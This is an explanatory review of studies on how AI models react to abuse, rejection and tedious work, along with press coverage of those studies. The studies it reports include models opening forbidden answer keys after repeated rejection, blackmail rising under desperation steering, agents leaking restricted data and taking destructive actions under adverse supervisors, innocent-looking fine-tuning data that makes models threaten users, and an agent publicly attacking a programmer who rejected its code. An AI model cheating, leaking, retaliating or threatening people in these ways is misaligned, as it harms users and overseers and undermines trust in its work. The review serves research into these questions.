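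AI companies can collect much better figures. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked code from Claude Code, its programming assistant. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the code checks users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, described this as a way to track whether users get more frustrated from one release to the next. The method has the same weakness as the audit's word list, because a programmer who swears may be swearing at a bug rather than at Claude.

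None of these counts measured how users ranked the chatbot, so they cannot show whether people abuse chatbots they look down on or feel threatened by. Shao and colleagues' data come closest, because they include ratings of users' attitudes to AI's effect on work in the 17,004 conversations where the subject came up. Users were pessimistic in only 2.2% of these, or about 370 conversations. If these users were as rude as everyone else, only three or four of those conversations would be rude, so even a quarter of a million conversations are too few to show whether people who worry about AI taking jobs are ruder to it.

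## How language models respond to insults

A chatbot that receives an insult can carry on with the task, object, withdraw or retaliate by insulting the user back. Two experiments from 2026 tested different situations and got results that seem to conflict. In one, eight recent models mostly withdrew or kept working when a user abused them. In the other, an older version of ChatGPT produced swearing and threats when it wrote lines for strangers in arguments about parking.

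### Five messages of rising abuse

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, wrote eight scripts in which a user asks an assistant for help with something harmless, with two scripts each on coding, facts, planning and writing. Each script had five user messages that became increasingly hostile: a neutral request, frustration, an insult, personal abuse and sustained abuse. The researchers ran every script three times in English and three times in Chinese on each model, for a total of 48 conversations per model. They sent all five messages regardless of how the model replied.

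The researchers accessed the models in July 2026 and gave them no instructions about how to behave, so the replies cannot have come from a sarcastic persona written by an operator. The companies that supply the models may still have added their own instructions.

The researchers counted disengagement as hard only if the model stated unconditionally that it would not continue and mentioned no way to resume. They counted any other visible withdrawal, such as pausing until the user was ready, as soft.

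The researchers also recorded whether each reply offered further help, did any work on a task and addressed the user's tone. These features can overlap with one another and with soft withdrawal. The table counts replies to the fifth message, out of 48 for each model:

| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Offered further help | Did some work | Addressed the user's tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
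| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |

The differences in hard disengagement are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers shuffled the models' names within matched conversations 100,000 times, and no shuffle produced differences as large as the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also still ranked highest whichever one of the eight scripts they left out.

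Four models never disengaged hard, but they treated the user differently. Claude Fable 5 almost always objected to the abuse and always offered further help, but it did some work in only seven of its final replies. Grok 4.5 objected in 36 and did some work in 44. Nobody checked the quality of the work. A user who still wanted a bug fixed would usually have got something to try from Grok 4.5 and an invitation to continue from Claude Fable 5.

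OpenAI's two models also differed, with 15 hard disengagements for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Both learned from human writing, so imitation of how people react to insults is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Differences in later training or in the provider's instructions probably matter too.

Language made little difference overall. Hard disengagement occurred in 30 of the 192 English conversations and 32 of the 192 Chinese ones, though some models disengaged more in one language than in the other.

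### When models withdrew

No model disengaged hard in reply to any of the first three messages. Across all eight models, it happened 4 times after the fourth message and 62 times after the fifth. Abuse may have a cumulative effect, but the later messages were also nastier, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

In a smaller set of conversations, the user stayed frustrated for all five messages but never became personally insulting. Only two scripts appeared in both this set and the abusive one. In those two, 11 of 96 abusive conversations ended in hard disengagement, compared with 1 of 64 frustrated ones. Insults may therefore lead to disengagement more often than complaints, although the two versions also differed in other wording.

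Three other language models classified every reply without being told which model had written it, and the majority decided each label. Human coders then checked a large sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judges scored 0.84 for hard disengagement and between 0.64 and 0.68 for soft withdrawal. The counts of soft withdrawal are less reliable because it is often hard to tell whether a model has paused or is just being brief.

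Hard disengagement was also only a statement, because the models could not close the conversation and the next scripted message arrived regardless. A model disengaged hard after the fourth message in four conversations, but did so again after the fifth in only one of them.

### Withdrawal is not retaliation

Guey and colleagues did not record whether the models insulted the user back, apologised, joked or expressed moral condemnation. In at least 15 of its 48 final replies, DeepSeek V4 Pro neither withdrew nor did any work. Those replies may have been apologies, but the counts do not rule out jibes.

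When Gemini 3.1 Pro withdraws, its replies sound more like obedience to a user who has made it clear that the model is unwelcome than like punishment. A typical one was "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and none of its final replies addressed the user's tone. Withdrawal could be read as punishment because the user loses something and people sometimes punish each other with silence, but the wording doesn't suggest this.

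The researchers have published all 2,240 replies, including those from the frustrated conversations, so someone could count insults and sarcasm in them without rerunning the experiment.

### Five arguments over parking

The other experiment did measure hostile language. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested whether ChatGPT follows a rule they had earlier proposed for human conversation, the principle of (im)politeness reciprocity. It holds that people feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness of whoever they are talking to. Tantucci and Culpeper compare this to balancing accounts. A polite request creates a credit, which the other person can repay by agreeing politely, and an insult creates a debit, which a counter-insult can settle.

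People don't always follow the principle of replying in kind. Someone may ignore an insult to take the moral high ground, and a boss can get away with not returning an employee's courtesy. Tantucci and Culpeper argue that these exceptions still depend on the principle, because ignoring an insult is only impressive if people expect a reply in kind.

Their material was five YouTube videos of real arguments over parking. They gave every turn in these arguments a score:

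impoliteness = 2 × impolite constructions + impolite words + 1 if it uses "you" + scaled length

An impolite construction is a set pattern that people use to insult or threaten, such as "you" followed by an insulting noun. Scaled length is how many standard deviations a turn is above or below the average length.

In one video, a man tells a driver that she is going the wrong way, calls her "love" and threatens to have her arrested if her car touches him. The threat counts as one construction, there are no impolite words, "you" adds a point and the turn is 1.9 standard deviations longer than average:

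2 × 1 + 0 + 1 + 1.9 = 4.9

A bare "No" later in the same argument scores −1.3 because it is so short. The sarcastic "love" adds nothing to the score because the formula counts only explicit rudeness. The researchers recorded sarcasm and insinuation separately, as implied impoliteness.

They then took ChatGPT through each argument step by step, giving it the conversation so far and asking for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. After each answer, they asked it to explain its choice. The next step used what the people in the video had really said, so ChatGPT's suggestions didn't affect the rest of the argument.

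### Milder words and more sarcasm

The researchers compared ChatGPT's lines with the real ones using Bayesian regressions, which give a range of likely values for each difference:

| Measure | ChatGPT | People | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score per turn | 1.04 | 1.57 | 0.08 to 0.97 |
| Impolite words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
| Gap from the score of the turn it answers | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.44 to 0.65 |
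| Turns with implied impoliteness | 27% | 9% | ChatGPT's odds 2.1 to 6.0 times as high |

ChatGPT was less impolite than the people overall, mainly because it used fewer swear words and other impolite words and relied more on implication. In one argument, a driver threatens to smash a man's glasses into his face, and the man swears at him. ChatGPT instead had the man reply, "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

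The formula gives no points for this kind of sarcasm, so it may make ChatGPT seem milder than it was. Tantucci and Culpeper warn that implied rudeness is not necessarily less offensive, and they cite a small earlier study in which people rated unconventional insults as more impolite, other things being equal. They could have tested whether ChatGPT's lines were gentler by asking people to rate both sets without telling them who had written which.

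Replies from both ChatGPT and people scored about as harsh as the turns they answered, which Tantucci and Culpeper take as evidence that ChatGPT kept to the reciprocity principle. But the estimate is so imprecise that ChatGPT's replies could on average have been half a point milder than the turns they answered, which is roughly the whole difference between ChatGPT and the people.

ChatGPT's impoliteness also rose as the arguments went on, by 0.08 points per turn (95% interval 0.01 to 0.14), or one point every 12 or 13 turns. Its later lines included swearing, personal insults and a threat to key someone's car.

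Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the memory of a hostile conversation can override the training that normally keeps ChatGPT polite. They call this the "AI moral dilemma", because developers want a system that talks like a human and also behaves better than humans do.

Human arguments tend to heat up, so ChatGPT's later lines were probably replies to ruder remarks. That alone could explain why they were ruder, without any effect of accumulated exposure to rudeness. The regression used only the turn's position in the argument and did not adjust for how rude the preceding turn was. A fairer test would give ChatGPT the same late turn with and without the earlier conversation. If its reply were ruder with the earlier conversation, accumulated exposure would be the likelier cause.

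### Did ChatGPT "learn to seek revenge"?

Nobody in the experiment insulted ChatGPT. The drivers and passers-by insulted one another, and none of them received its replies. Lancaster University's press release about the study, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, nevertheless opens by saying that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", which would require someone to have wronged them.

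The researchers asked ChatGPT what a particular person would plausibly say next, and in a furious argument the plausible answer is often an insult. Writing that insult is not necessarily retaliation, just as a novelist who writes a convincing bully is not taking revenge. ChatGPT's explanations of its lines fit this reading, because it discussed the speakers in the third person and called one line a "projected reply". Models' explanations of their output aren't reliable evidence of how they produced it, but these match the researchers' task. ChatGPT also sometimes asked the researchers to confirm that the offensive material was for an academic project.

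In one argument, ChatGPT wrote a ruder line than the real person had spoken. A woman who had arrived late in the dispute said "Excuse me" and asked a man to move, but ChatGPT had her tell him to "get a grip". Tantucci and Culpeper find this especially worrying. ChatGPT predicted her reply wrongly, though, perhaps because it based her tone on that of the people already in the ugly argument.

"Learn" is misleading too. The researchers put the arguments in the model's context rather than training it on them, so the effect would disappear in a new chat.

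The experiment is still evidence for imitation as one possible cause of hostile output, because ChatGPT's lines grew ruder in situations where people's own words did. People ask chatbots to draft replies in real disputes, so a chatbot that supplies the most plausible next line could make a quarrel worse even if nobody has been rude to it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews that the conversations came from GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since updated its default systems and made its models more reliable in long conversations (*ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, 2026). Newer models may well be more restrained. But the spokesperson's reply does not address the main weakness of the revenge claim, which is the prompt. A newer model might be equally rude if asked to write realistic dialogue.

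Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen, who found that the same generation of ChatGPT engaged less than usual when prompts were rude to it, but did not become clearly impolite itself. This response is closer to the soft withdrawal that Guey and colleagues found than to the threats in the parking arguments.

A proper test of retaliation would combine the two experiments. Researchers would insult a model directly over several messages and score its replies for insults, threats and sarcasm. They would also need a comparison user who is equally foul-mouthed about someone else, such as a landlord. Greater hostility toward the user who insulted the model would indicate retaliation, because a model that was only matching the conversation's tone would become sharper with both users.

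### Rude prompts and accuracy

A model could also respond to rudeness by giving worse answers, which would be harder to notice than an insult. The evidence is mixed. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin et al., 2024) tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese and found that impolite ones often led to worse performance, though extreme politeness did not reliably help. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found the opposite with GPT-4o, which answered 84.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite.

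Dobariya and Kumar used only 50 questions, so the gap is just two questions. Small changes in wording can affect a model's accuracy even when they are unrelated to manners, so neither result shows that models punish rude users or try harder for them. The results suggest that any effect of rudeness on accuracy is inconsistent across models and languages.

### Training data that makes a model lose its composure

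The models in the abuse experiment reacted differently from one another. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) shows that training data can change how a model reacts to insults, even when the data seems unrelated to them.

Researchers studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. One of the eight behaviours they tried to produce was "acting distressed", which means losing composure when a user is hostile. The model might call itself useless, apologise repeatedly or give up, or it might respond with anger, sarcasm or insults aimed at the user. Calmly setting a boundary did not count, nor did an ordinary apology followed by a correction.

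One test of whether language models lose their composure used 80 hostile messages. The messages were furious demands in capital letters, personal insults, or accusations that the model had caused a disaster such as a deleted database. An AI judge scored each reply 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly the model had lost its composure. Before any fine-tuning, the small model Qwen3-1.7B averaged less than 0.06.

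The researchers used several automated methods to find datasets that would raise this score while looking innocent. One worked like selective breeding:

1. A language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, many on ordinary topics such as financial advice.
2. It turned each description into about 150 questions and answers.
3. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on them and measured its reactions to hostile messages.
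4. They also had AI judges rate how natural the data looked and how hard the side effect was to guess.
5. The best descriptions survived, and the language model made small changes to them for the next round.

Together, the methods found 1,279 datasets that made the model act distressed, more than for any of the other seven behaviours. One consisted of everyday questions with no obvious connection to distress. AI judges rated it just as natural as real training data, but a model fine-tuned on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

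People found such effects hard to foresee. In a test covering all eight behaviours, 21 machine-learning researchers read samples of the data and tried to pick a behaviour it caused. They were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A developer could therefore make a model touchy by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a similar accident, in which Anthropic found that training data about business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

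The researchers were searching for harmful datasets, so the large number they found doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. The increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. Across all eight behaviours, 72% of the datasets also worked on all five other models tested, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. The tests also used single messages, so they didn't measure how abuse builds up.

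The count of 1,279 also combines models that apologised desperately with models that insulted the user, and only the second kind would be retaliating. Ye and colleagues studied threats against users as a separate behaviour, using 96 prompts, some of which had the user insulting or threatening the model. Qwen3-1.7B made no threats in its 384 replies before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on innocent-looking data could make it threaten people. A threatening reply to an insult might therefore result more from the model's training than from the insult.

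### Representations of emotion inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for whatever connects hostile input to hostile output. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

The researchers began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. As a model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result, which they call an emotion vector, is a pattern of activity specific to that emotion.

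The vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. The "angry" vector was active when a user described a colleague taking credit for their work, even though the message didn't mention anger. The researchers also wrote a message about taking a painkiller and changed only the dose. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors influence the model's behaviour. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, like those used for chess players. Activities that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ratings (a correlation of −0.74). To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers added the vector to the model's internal activations while it read about certain activities. The ratings of those activities fell by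 303 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of that size would take an activity from being chosen half the time to about 15% of the time.

This result shows that the representations help cause the model's choices. The researchers also found that emotion vectors affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks and resorts to blackmail. An insult could plausibly work the same way, by activating a representation of anger that makes angry words more likely. The model would then be imitating people by applying a general concept of anger, learned from human writing, to new situations, and not only by copying phrases from old quarrels.

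But the same vectors respond to anyone's emotions. If the "angry" vector became active during an abusive conversation, it might be tracking the user's anger rather than the assistant's. A model also has to recognise anger to respond to it calmly. In a test with 12 emotional messages from users, including the one about the colleague, the "loving" vector was active every time. The researchers think this reflects the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy.

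Researchers found no sign that the assistant has a lasting mood stored in its internal activity. The model can still draw on earlier text and the emotions represented there, so something like a grudge could exist within one conversation.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that these representations produce and that resembles how a person acts under the influence of an emotion. They stress that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience.

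A commentary from Luo Lab at Stanford University suggests that the experiments point to a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention for language models. A company might watch for activity along the "hostile" vector and step in before the model sends a reply, but it would first have to work out whose hostility the vector represents.

### Letting Claude end a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a conversation in its consumer chat products when a user is persistently harmful or abusive (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). The user can then send no more messages in that conversation.

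Anthropic let Claude leave potentially distressing conversations mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but wanted to take easy precautions in case it does. It said the feature was also relevant to alignment and to its safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic based the decision partly on tests of Claude Opus 4 before its release. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a "pattern of apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. When it could end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones. The company's examples of harmful requests were requests for sexual content involving children and for information that would help someone commit large-scale violence.

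Anthropic observed apparent distress in Claude mainly when users persisted with harmful requests "and/or abuse" after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them, so it is unclear how Claude would have reacted to prolonged insults alone. The apparent distress might also be imitation.

Claude may end a conversation only when the user asks it to or, as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. Anthropic tells it not to do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The company expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature. A reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* but could not get the model to end the conversation.

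Claude's conversation-ending feature is difficult to classify as hard or soft disengagement. It closes the conversation, which Gemini 3.1 Pro's farewells in the abuse experiment did not. But users can edit an earlier message and continue from there, and their other conversations are unaffected. The feature also does little to punish users, since anyone who wants to keep insulting Claude can open a new chat immediately.

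## AI agents given tedious work and harsh managers

People can come to hate a job even if nobody insults them, for instance when their boss keeps sending back the same report without explaining what is wrong. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested whether similar treatment changes the opinions AI agents express. They also varied how polite the manager was, so they could compare the effects of rudeness and pointless work.

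The idea came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *AI seems to turn Marxist after overwork, top researchers find* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a few agents there had written about Marxism and that other agents upvoted their posts. The usual explanation was that the models had learned from left-leaning academic writing. Nguyen suspected that the agents' situation also mattered, because they did a lot of work and got none of the reward.

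### Worker C

The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four, and asked it to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four working conditions:

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with specific feedback, or five to six rounds of revision without explanation |
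| Pay | Equal credits for all four workers, or unequal credits that depended on performance, depended on a coin flip or favoured a human-operated system |
| Manager's tone | Collaborative and respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The researchers tested all 32 combinations, averaging 115 sessions each. Because they paired each kind of work with each kind of manager, they could estimate the effect of each condition separately.

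In the tedious version, the agent's summaries were good enough, but the manager said only that the work "still isn't fully meeting the rubric". Agents learned about their pay after finishing the task.

Each agent then rated political statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, trade unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to AI. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

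### A small but consistent shift

Agents given tedious work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy than agents given light work. The difference was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. It was largest for the statement "Society needs radical restructuring".

The standardised effect was largest in Sonnet, with a d of about −0.6. This measure divides the change in the average by the standard deviation, so a 5% shift gives a larger d when answers vary little. If Sonnet's average fell by 0.3 points, a d of −0.6 would mean that its answers had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same fall would give a d of −0.2.

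Imas and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because the treatment was fairly weak. An agent in a real job might face hundreds of rejections, but the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would keep growing.

After tedious work, Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, more critical of inequality and more likely to say that AI companies must treat their models fairly. The other two models showed none of these changes. Sonnet started as the least progressive of the three, so it may simply have had more room to shift in that direction. The researchers ran the experiment three times with Sonnet, so its results are the most reliable.

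"Unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of writing by agents with tedious work. Futurism quotes a Claude agent that wrote, "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is".

"Overwork" may be the wrong name for the cause. Rewriting a summary six times is not much work for a language model, and the tedious version differed from the light one in having more rounds of work, less useful feedback and a manager who rejected adequate summaries. Any of these could have changed the agents' answers. Giving some agents six rounds with a clear reason for each rejection would show whether the repetition or the arbitrary rejections mattered.

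### What the manager did and how the manager spoke

Neither the manager's tone nor the pay made a big difference to the agents' attitudes. Imas and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, given how much people discuss the way agents respond to human treatment. The result also fits poorly with Nguyen's original idea, since agents that received less than their share did not become much more radical.

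What the manager did with the work mattered more than how the manager spoke. Curt managers had no clear effect, which suggests that models do not simply answer hostility with hostility. Similarly, in the abuse experiment by Guey and colleagues, most models responded to insults by withdrawing or carrying on with the task.

The experiment is a weak test of how insults affect agents, because a curt manager is much milder than a user who calls a chatbot worthless. The treatments also differed in strength. Agents heard about their pay only once, and the credits may have had little effect on a model that had nothing to buy with them. Agents had their work rejected five or six times, and were given more work each time.

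Rejecting good work without giving a reason is arguably also mistreatment, even when the manager is polite. The result is therefore evidence against rudeness having a special effect, but it doesn't show that agents are indifferent to how people treat them.

The agents' answers were not retaliation either, since agreeing that society needs restructuring does nothing to the manager.

Some press reports blurred these distinctions. The researchers assigned the conditions independently and told half the agents nothing about consequences, but Futurism describes the researchers making the job steadily worse and warning the agents of increasingly cruel punishments. Mint's *Can AI agents of the world unite?* likewise presents unexplained rejection, threats and lack of reward as a single ordeal. Readers of either article could easily conclude that threats and harsh bosses had radicalised the agents.

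Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* correctly reports that tone and pay had little effect, though it describes the agents as toiling "for hours on end". Infobae's *La sociedad necesita una reestructuración radical* (2026) also identifies repeated rejection, rather than unfair pay or rude management, as the main cause.

### Notes to a future worker

An attitude an agent picks up during a session normally disappears when the session ends. But many agents now save what they have learned in notes, often called skills files, which later instances read before starting work. Imas and colleagues ran another 320 sessions to test whether such notes would pass attitudes on to later instances.

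Agents first worked under the same conditions as before. The researchers then asked each one to imagine saving a brief note for a future instance of itself "working in a different setting". The note was to record the most important things the agent had noticed, learned or realised. New agents received the notes and did the light version of the job, in which their work was accepted quickly and the feedback was clear.

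On average, agents that inherited notes written during tedious work expressed more radical attitudes in the survey, even though their own work was easy. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions, and these descriptions were apparently enough to affect the next agent's answers.

In a note, one Gemini agent told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice", to look for some way to appeal, and to "simply execute the task as given" if there was none. Futurism describes the notes as agents agitating with their co-workers, but this agent recommended obedience when no appeal was possible.

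A note about arbitrary managers enters the new agent's context just as the rejections entered the old one's, so the transfer does not require anything like a lasting grudge. A human's note about a bad job might have the same effect. The researchers could have tested this by giving some agents a note that described the same conditions but came from someone else.

The instruction probably also made the effect stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Tips about one rubric don't help much in "a different setting", so the agents had good reason to write about their experience instead. A programming agent's skills file is more likely to contain commands and known bugs.

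Text that passes between agents without human review can cause trouble whether or not the attitudes in it are real. Operators may not read files that agents write for other agents, and Imas and colleagues warn that filtering the files heavily could remove the information that makes them useful. A reader who commented on *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* called this the most important finding and thought it needed no political interpretation.

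### Role-play

The same reader argued that the models had completed a familiar pattern, that of the frustrated worker under bad management. Human class consciousness depends on material interests such as wages and rent, which a language model doesn't have. On this view, the agents adopted a persona that suited the situation, and their preferences did not change.

Imas and colleagues largely accept this. They do not claim that the agents are conscious, and Hall told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that the effect occurs at "more of a role-playing level". They reply that a persona can still matter. An agent that approves insurance claims or shortlists job applicants might make different decisions if it has taken on the outlook of an embittered worker.

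The role-play explanation fits the effect of rejection well but does not easily explain why rude managers and unfair pay had no effect. Human writing is full of complaints about both, so a model imitating a mistreated worker should have reacted to them too. Perhaps six rejections in a row were enough to bring out the persona, while a single piece of news about credits was too little.

### Signs of a test

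The researchers found clear evidence in some of the agents' writing that the agents knew they were in a study. A manager who repeatedly rejects good work with the same sentence looks suspicious, and a questionnaire about trade unions then makes the study's purpose easy to guess.

Test awareness alone can't explain the result, because agents with light work answered the same questionnaire. But it could if tedious work made the hypothesis more obvious and the models gave the answers that seemed expected. Test awareness could also have had the opposite effect, if agents that suspected a test played down their complaints. Imas and colleagues acknowledged that test awareness may limit how far their findings apply to agents in real jobs, and said they would work on the problem.

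Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, a later update from Hall's research network, describes one such attempt. Some models were told that their reasoning would be logged, published and reviewed, and they were compared with models given no such warning. But the experiment tests whether models will manipulate statistical analyses, and the update includes nothing further on overwork.

### Questions that invite political answers

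Imas and colleagues say that they gave the agents no ideological prompting. This is true of the job itself, but the survey afterwards asked about unions and redistribution, and the request for an opinion piece about their working conditions invited the agents to take a political position. They might never have mentioned unions or redistribution if nobody had asked.

The notes support this objection. When agents could write about whatever they thought most important, they described their working conditions and mostly left politics out. So the political language probably came from the questions, and the conditions affected which answers the agents gave.

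A survey also measures only a model's answers, not its behavior. Imas and colleagues suggest that agents might shirk or sabotage their work if they think the system is unfair. They did not test this but said they planned to.

### Choosing less tedious work

Later studies measured models' choices and actions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, a choice between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The model then had to do the version it chose, for example converting either 40 or 80 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

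Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically). The other three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The researchers compared how often models picked the shorter version of each, adjusting for the amount of text the work required.

Models generally avoided long tedious tasks more than long creative ones, and more capable models tended to show a bigger gap. The correlation between capability and this gap was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering. Among the nine that never did, it was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

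Wang and colleagues argue that test awareness is less of a problem here than in most studies, because the choice has real consequences for the model and there is no obviously right answer. They also doubt that training explains the preference, since companies want models that will do boring work. Another possibility is that models avoid mistakes, because they could get any item wrong in a list of 160 conversions, whereas a metaphor has no correct answer.

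The experimenters offered the shorter task and the models did it, so this is not shirking. But the results suggest that tedium can affect models' choices even when nobody rejects their work.

### Breaking rules after repeated rejection

Repeated rejection can make some models sound distraught. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers kept rejecting models' answers and scored the replies for frustration, counting 5 or more as high negative emotion. Over 70% of eight-turn conversations with Google's Gemma 27B reached that level, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

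*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rejection also changes what a model does. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, the model could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open a forbidden answer key, agree with a false statement or quit.

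The model misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral replies and in 65% after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. In one case, the model wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches" and would read the file.

This is the closest anyone has come to showing that the treatment in the overwork experiment leads to bad behaviour, but the behaviour looks more like cheating to finish a task than revenge. A model also learns from rejection that its honest attempts are failing, which gives it a reason to try something else even if the treatment itself has no effect. A control group that received the same number of rejections with helpful explanations would separate these possibilities better than neutral replies do.

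The model's internal activity gives some support to an emotional explanation. The researchers measured patterns associated with frustration and desperation just before each opportunity to misbehave. Each standard deviation increase in either measurement was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern did not increase misbehaviour, but the researchers strengthened it only slightly, so this is weak evidence against a causal role.

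Jhaveri and colleagues cite a stronger intervention from the emotion-vector experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which steering a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. The steering changed the model's internal activity directly, and there is no evidence that a few rejected summaries would produce an equally strong state.

The evidence is mixed on whether rejected models do worse work. Jhaveri and colleagues cite earlier research in which Gemma performed worse after repeated rejection. In their own experiment, however, rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

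### Bad managers who give bad orders

In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace to study when AI agents disclose restricted information, take destructive actions or do poor work. They ran six models through 210 tasks under 16 sets of conditions, varying the supervisor, the messages from other agents and the agent's stored memories.

Replacing a supportive supervisor with an adverse one raised unauthorised disclosure by 46.8 percentage points, destructive actions by 45.9 and poor work by 34.7. Luo and colleagues compare these increases to research on abusive supervision, in which badly treated employees harm their employer.

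The comparison is misleading because the supervisors differed in their instructions as well as in how they treated the agent. The adverse supervisor asked the agent to skip checks, disclose restricted material or carry out risky operations, while the supportive one urged caution. An agent that leaks a file because its supervisor asked for it is being obedient. To isolate the effect of rudeness, the experiment would need a rude supervisor who gave safe instructions.

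Stored memories raise a similar problem. Agents with negative memories, some full of resentment and suspicion, behaved much worse than agents whose memories encouraged caution; disclosure, for instance, was 36.8 points higher. This doesn't establish that the bitter notes in the overwork experiment could lead to sabotage, because some of the negative memories also presented skipping approval as normal, and the experimenters had designed them to be harmful. The notes that agents wrote for themselves were much milder.

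When the researchers gave agents with negative memories a supportive supervisor and cautious colleagues, unsafe behaviour rose by 14.5 points instead of falling. This fits badly with the idea that the agents held grudges, and Luo and colleagues do not know why it happened. They deny that current agents experience injustice or retaliate as people do, and attribute the behaviour to how models process instructions, messages and memories.

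### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether agents work worse, refuse tasks or sabotage them after the overwork experiment's tedious condition. The experiments that measure agents' actions either use a different kind of treatment or, like *Workerville*, combine mistreatment with bad instructions.

Such a test would not be hard to build. After tedious or light work, each agent would get the same new task, such as checking a spreadsheet, and permission to decline it. Half the agents would work for the manager who had judged their summaries, and half for a new one. The researchers would plant errors in the spreadsheet and count how many each agent reported, without asking about politics.

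If agents whose work was rejected missed more errors for both managers, a general drop in effort or a longer, more confusing context could explain it. Retaliation would be a much more plausible explanation if they missed more errors only for the manager who had rejected their work.

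## An AI agent's public attack on a programmer who rejected its code

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun appeared to retaliate publicly against Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had rejected its code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a computer and use the internet with little supervision. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change to matplotlib's code, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. The library has about 130 million downloads a month, according to a passage by Shambaugh that jmason (2026) quotes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

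### From a code change to a "counterattack"

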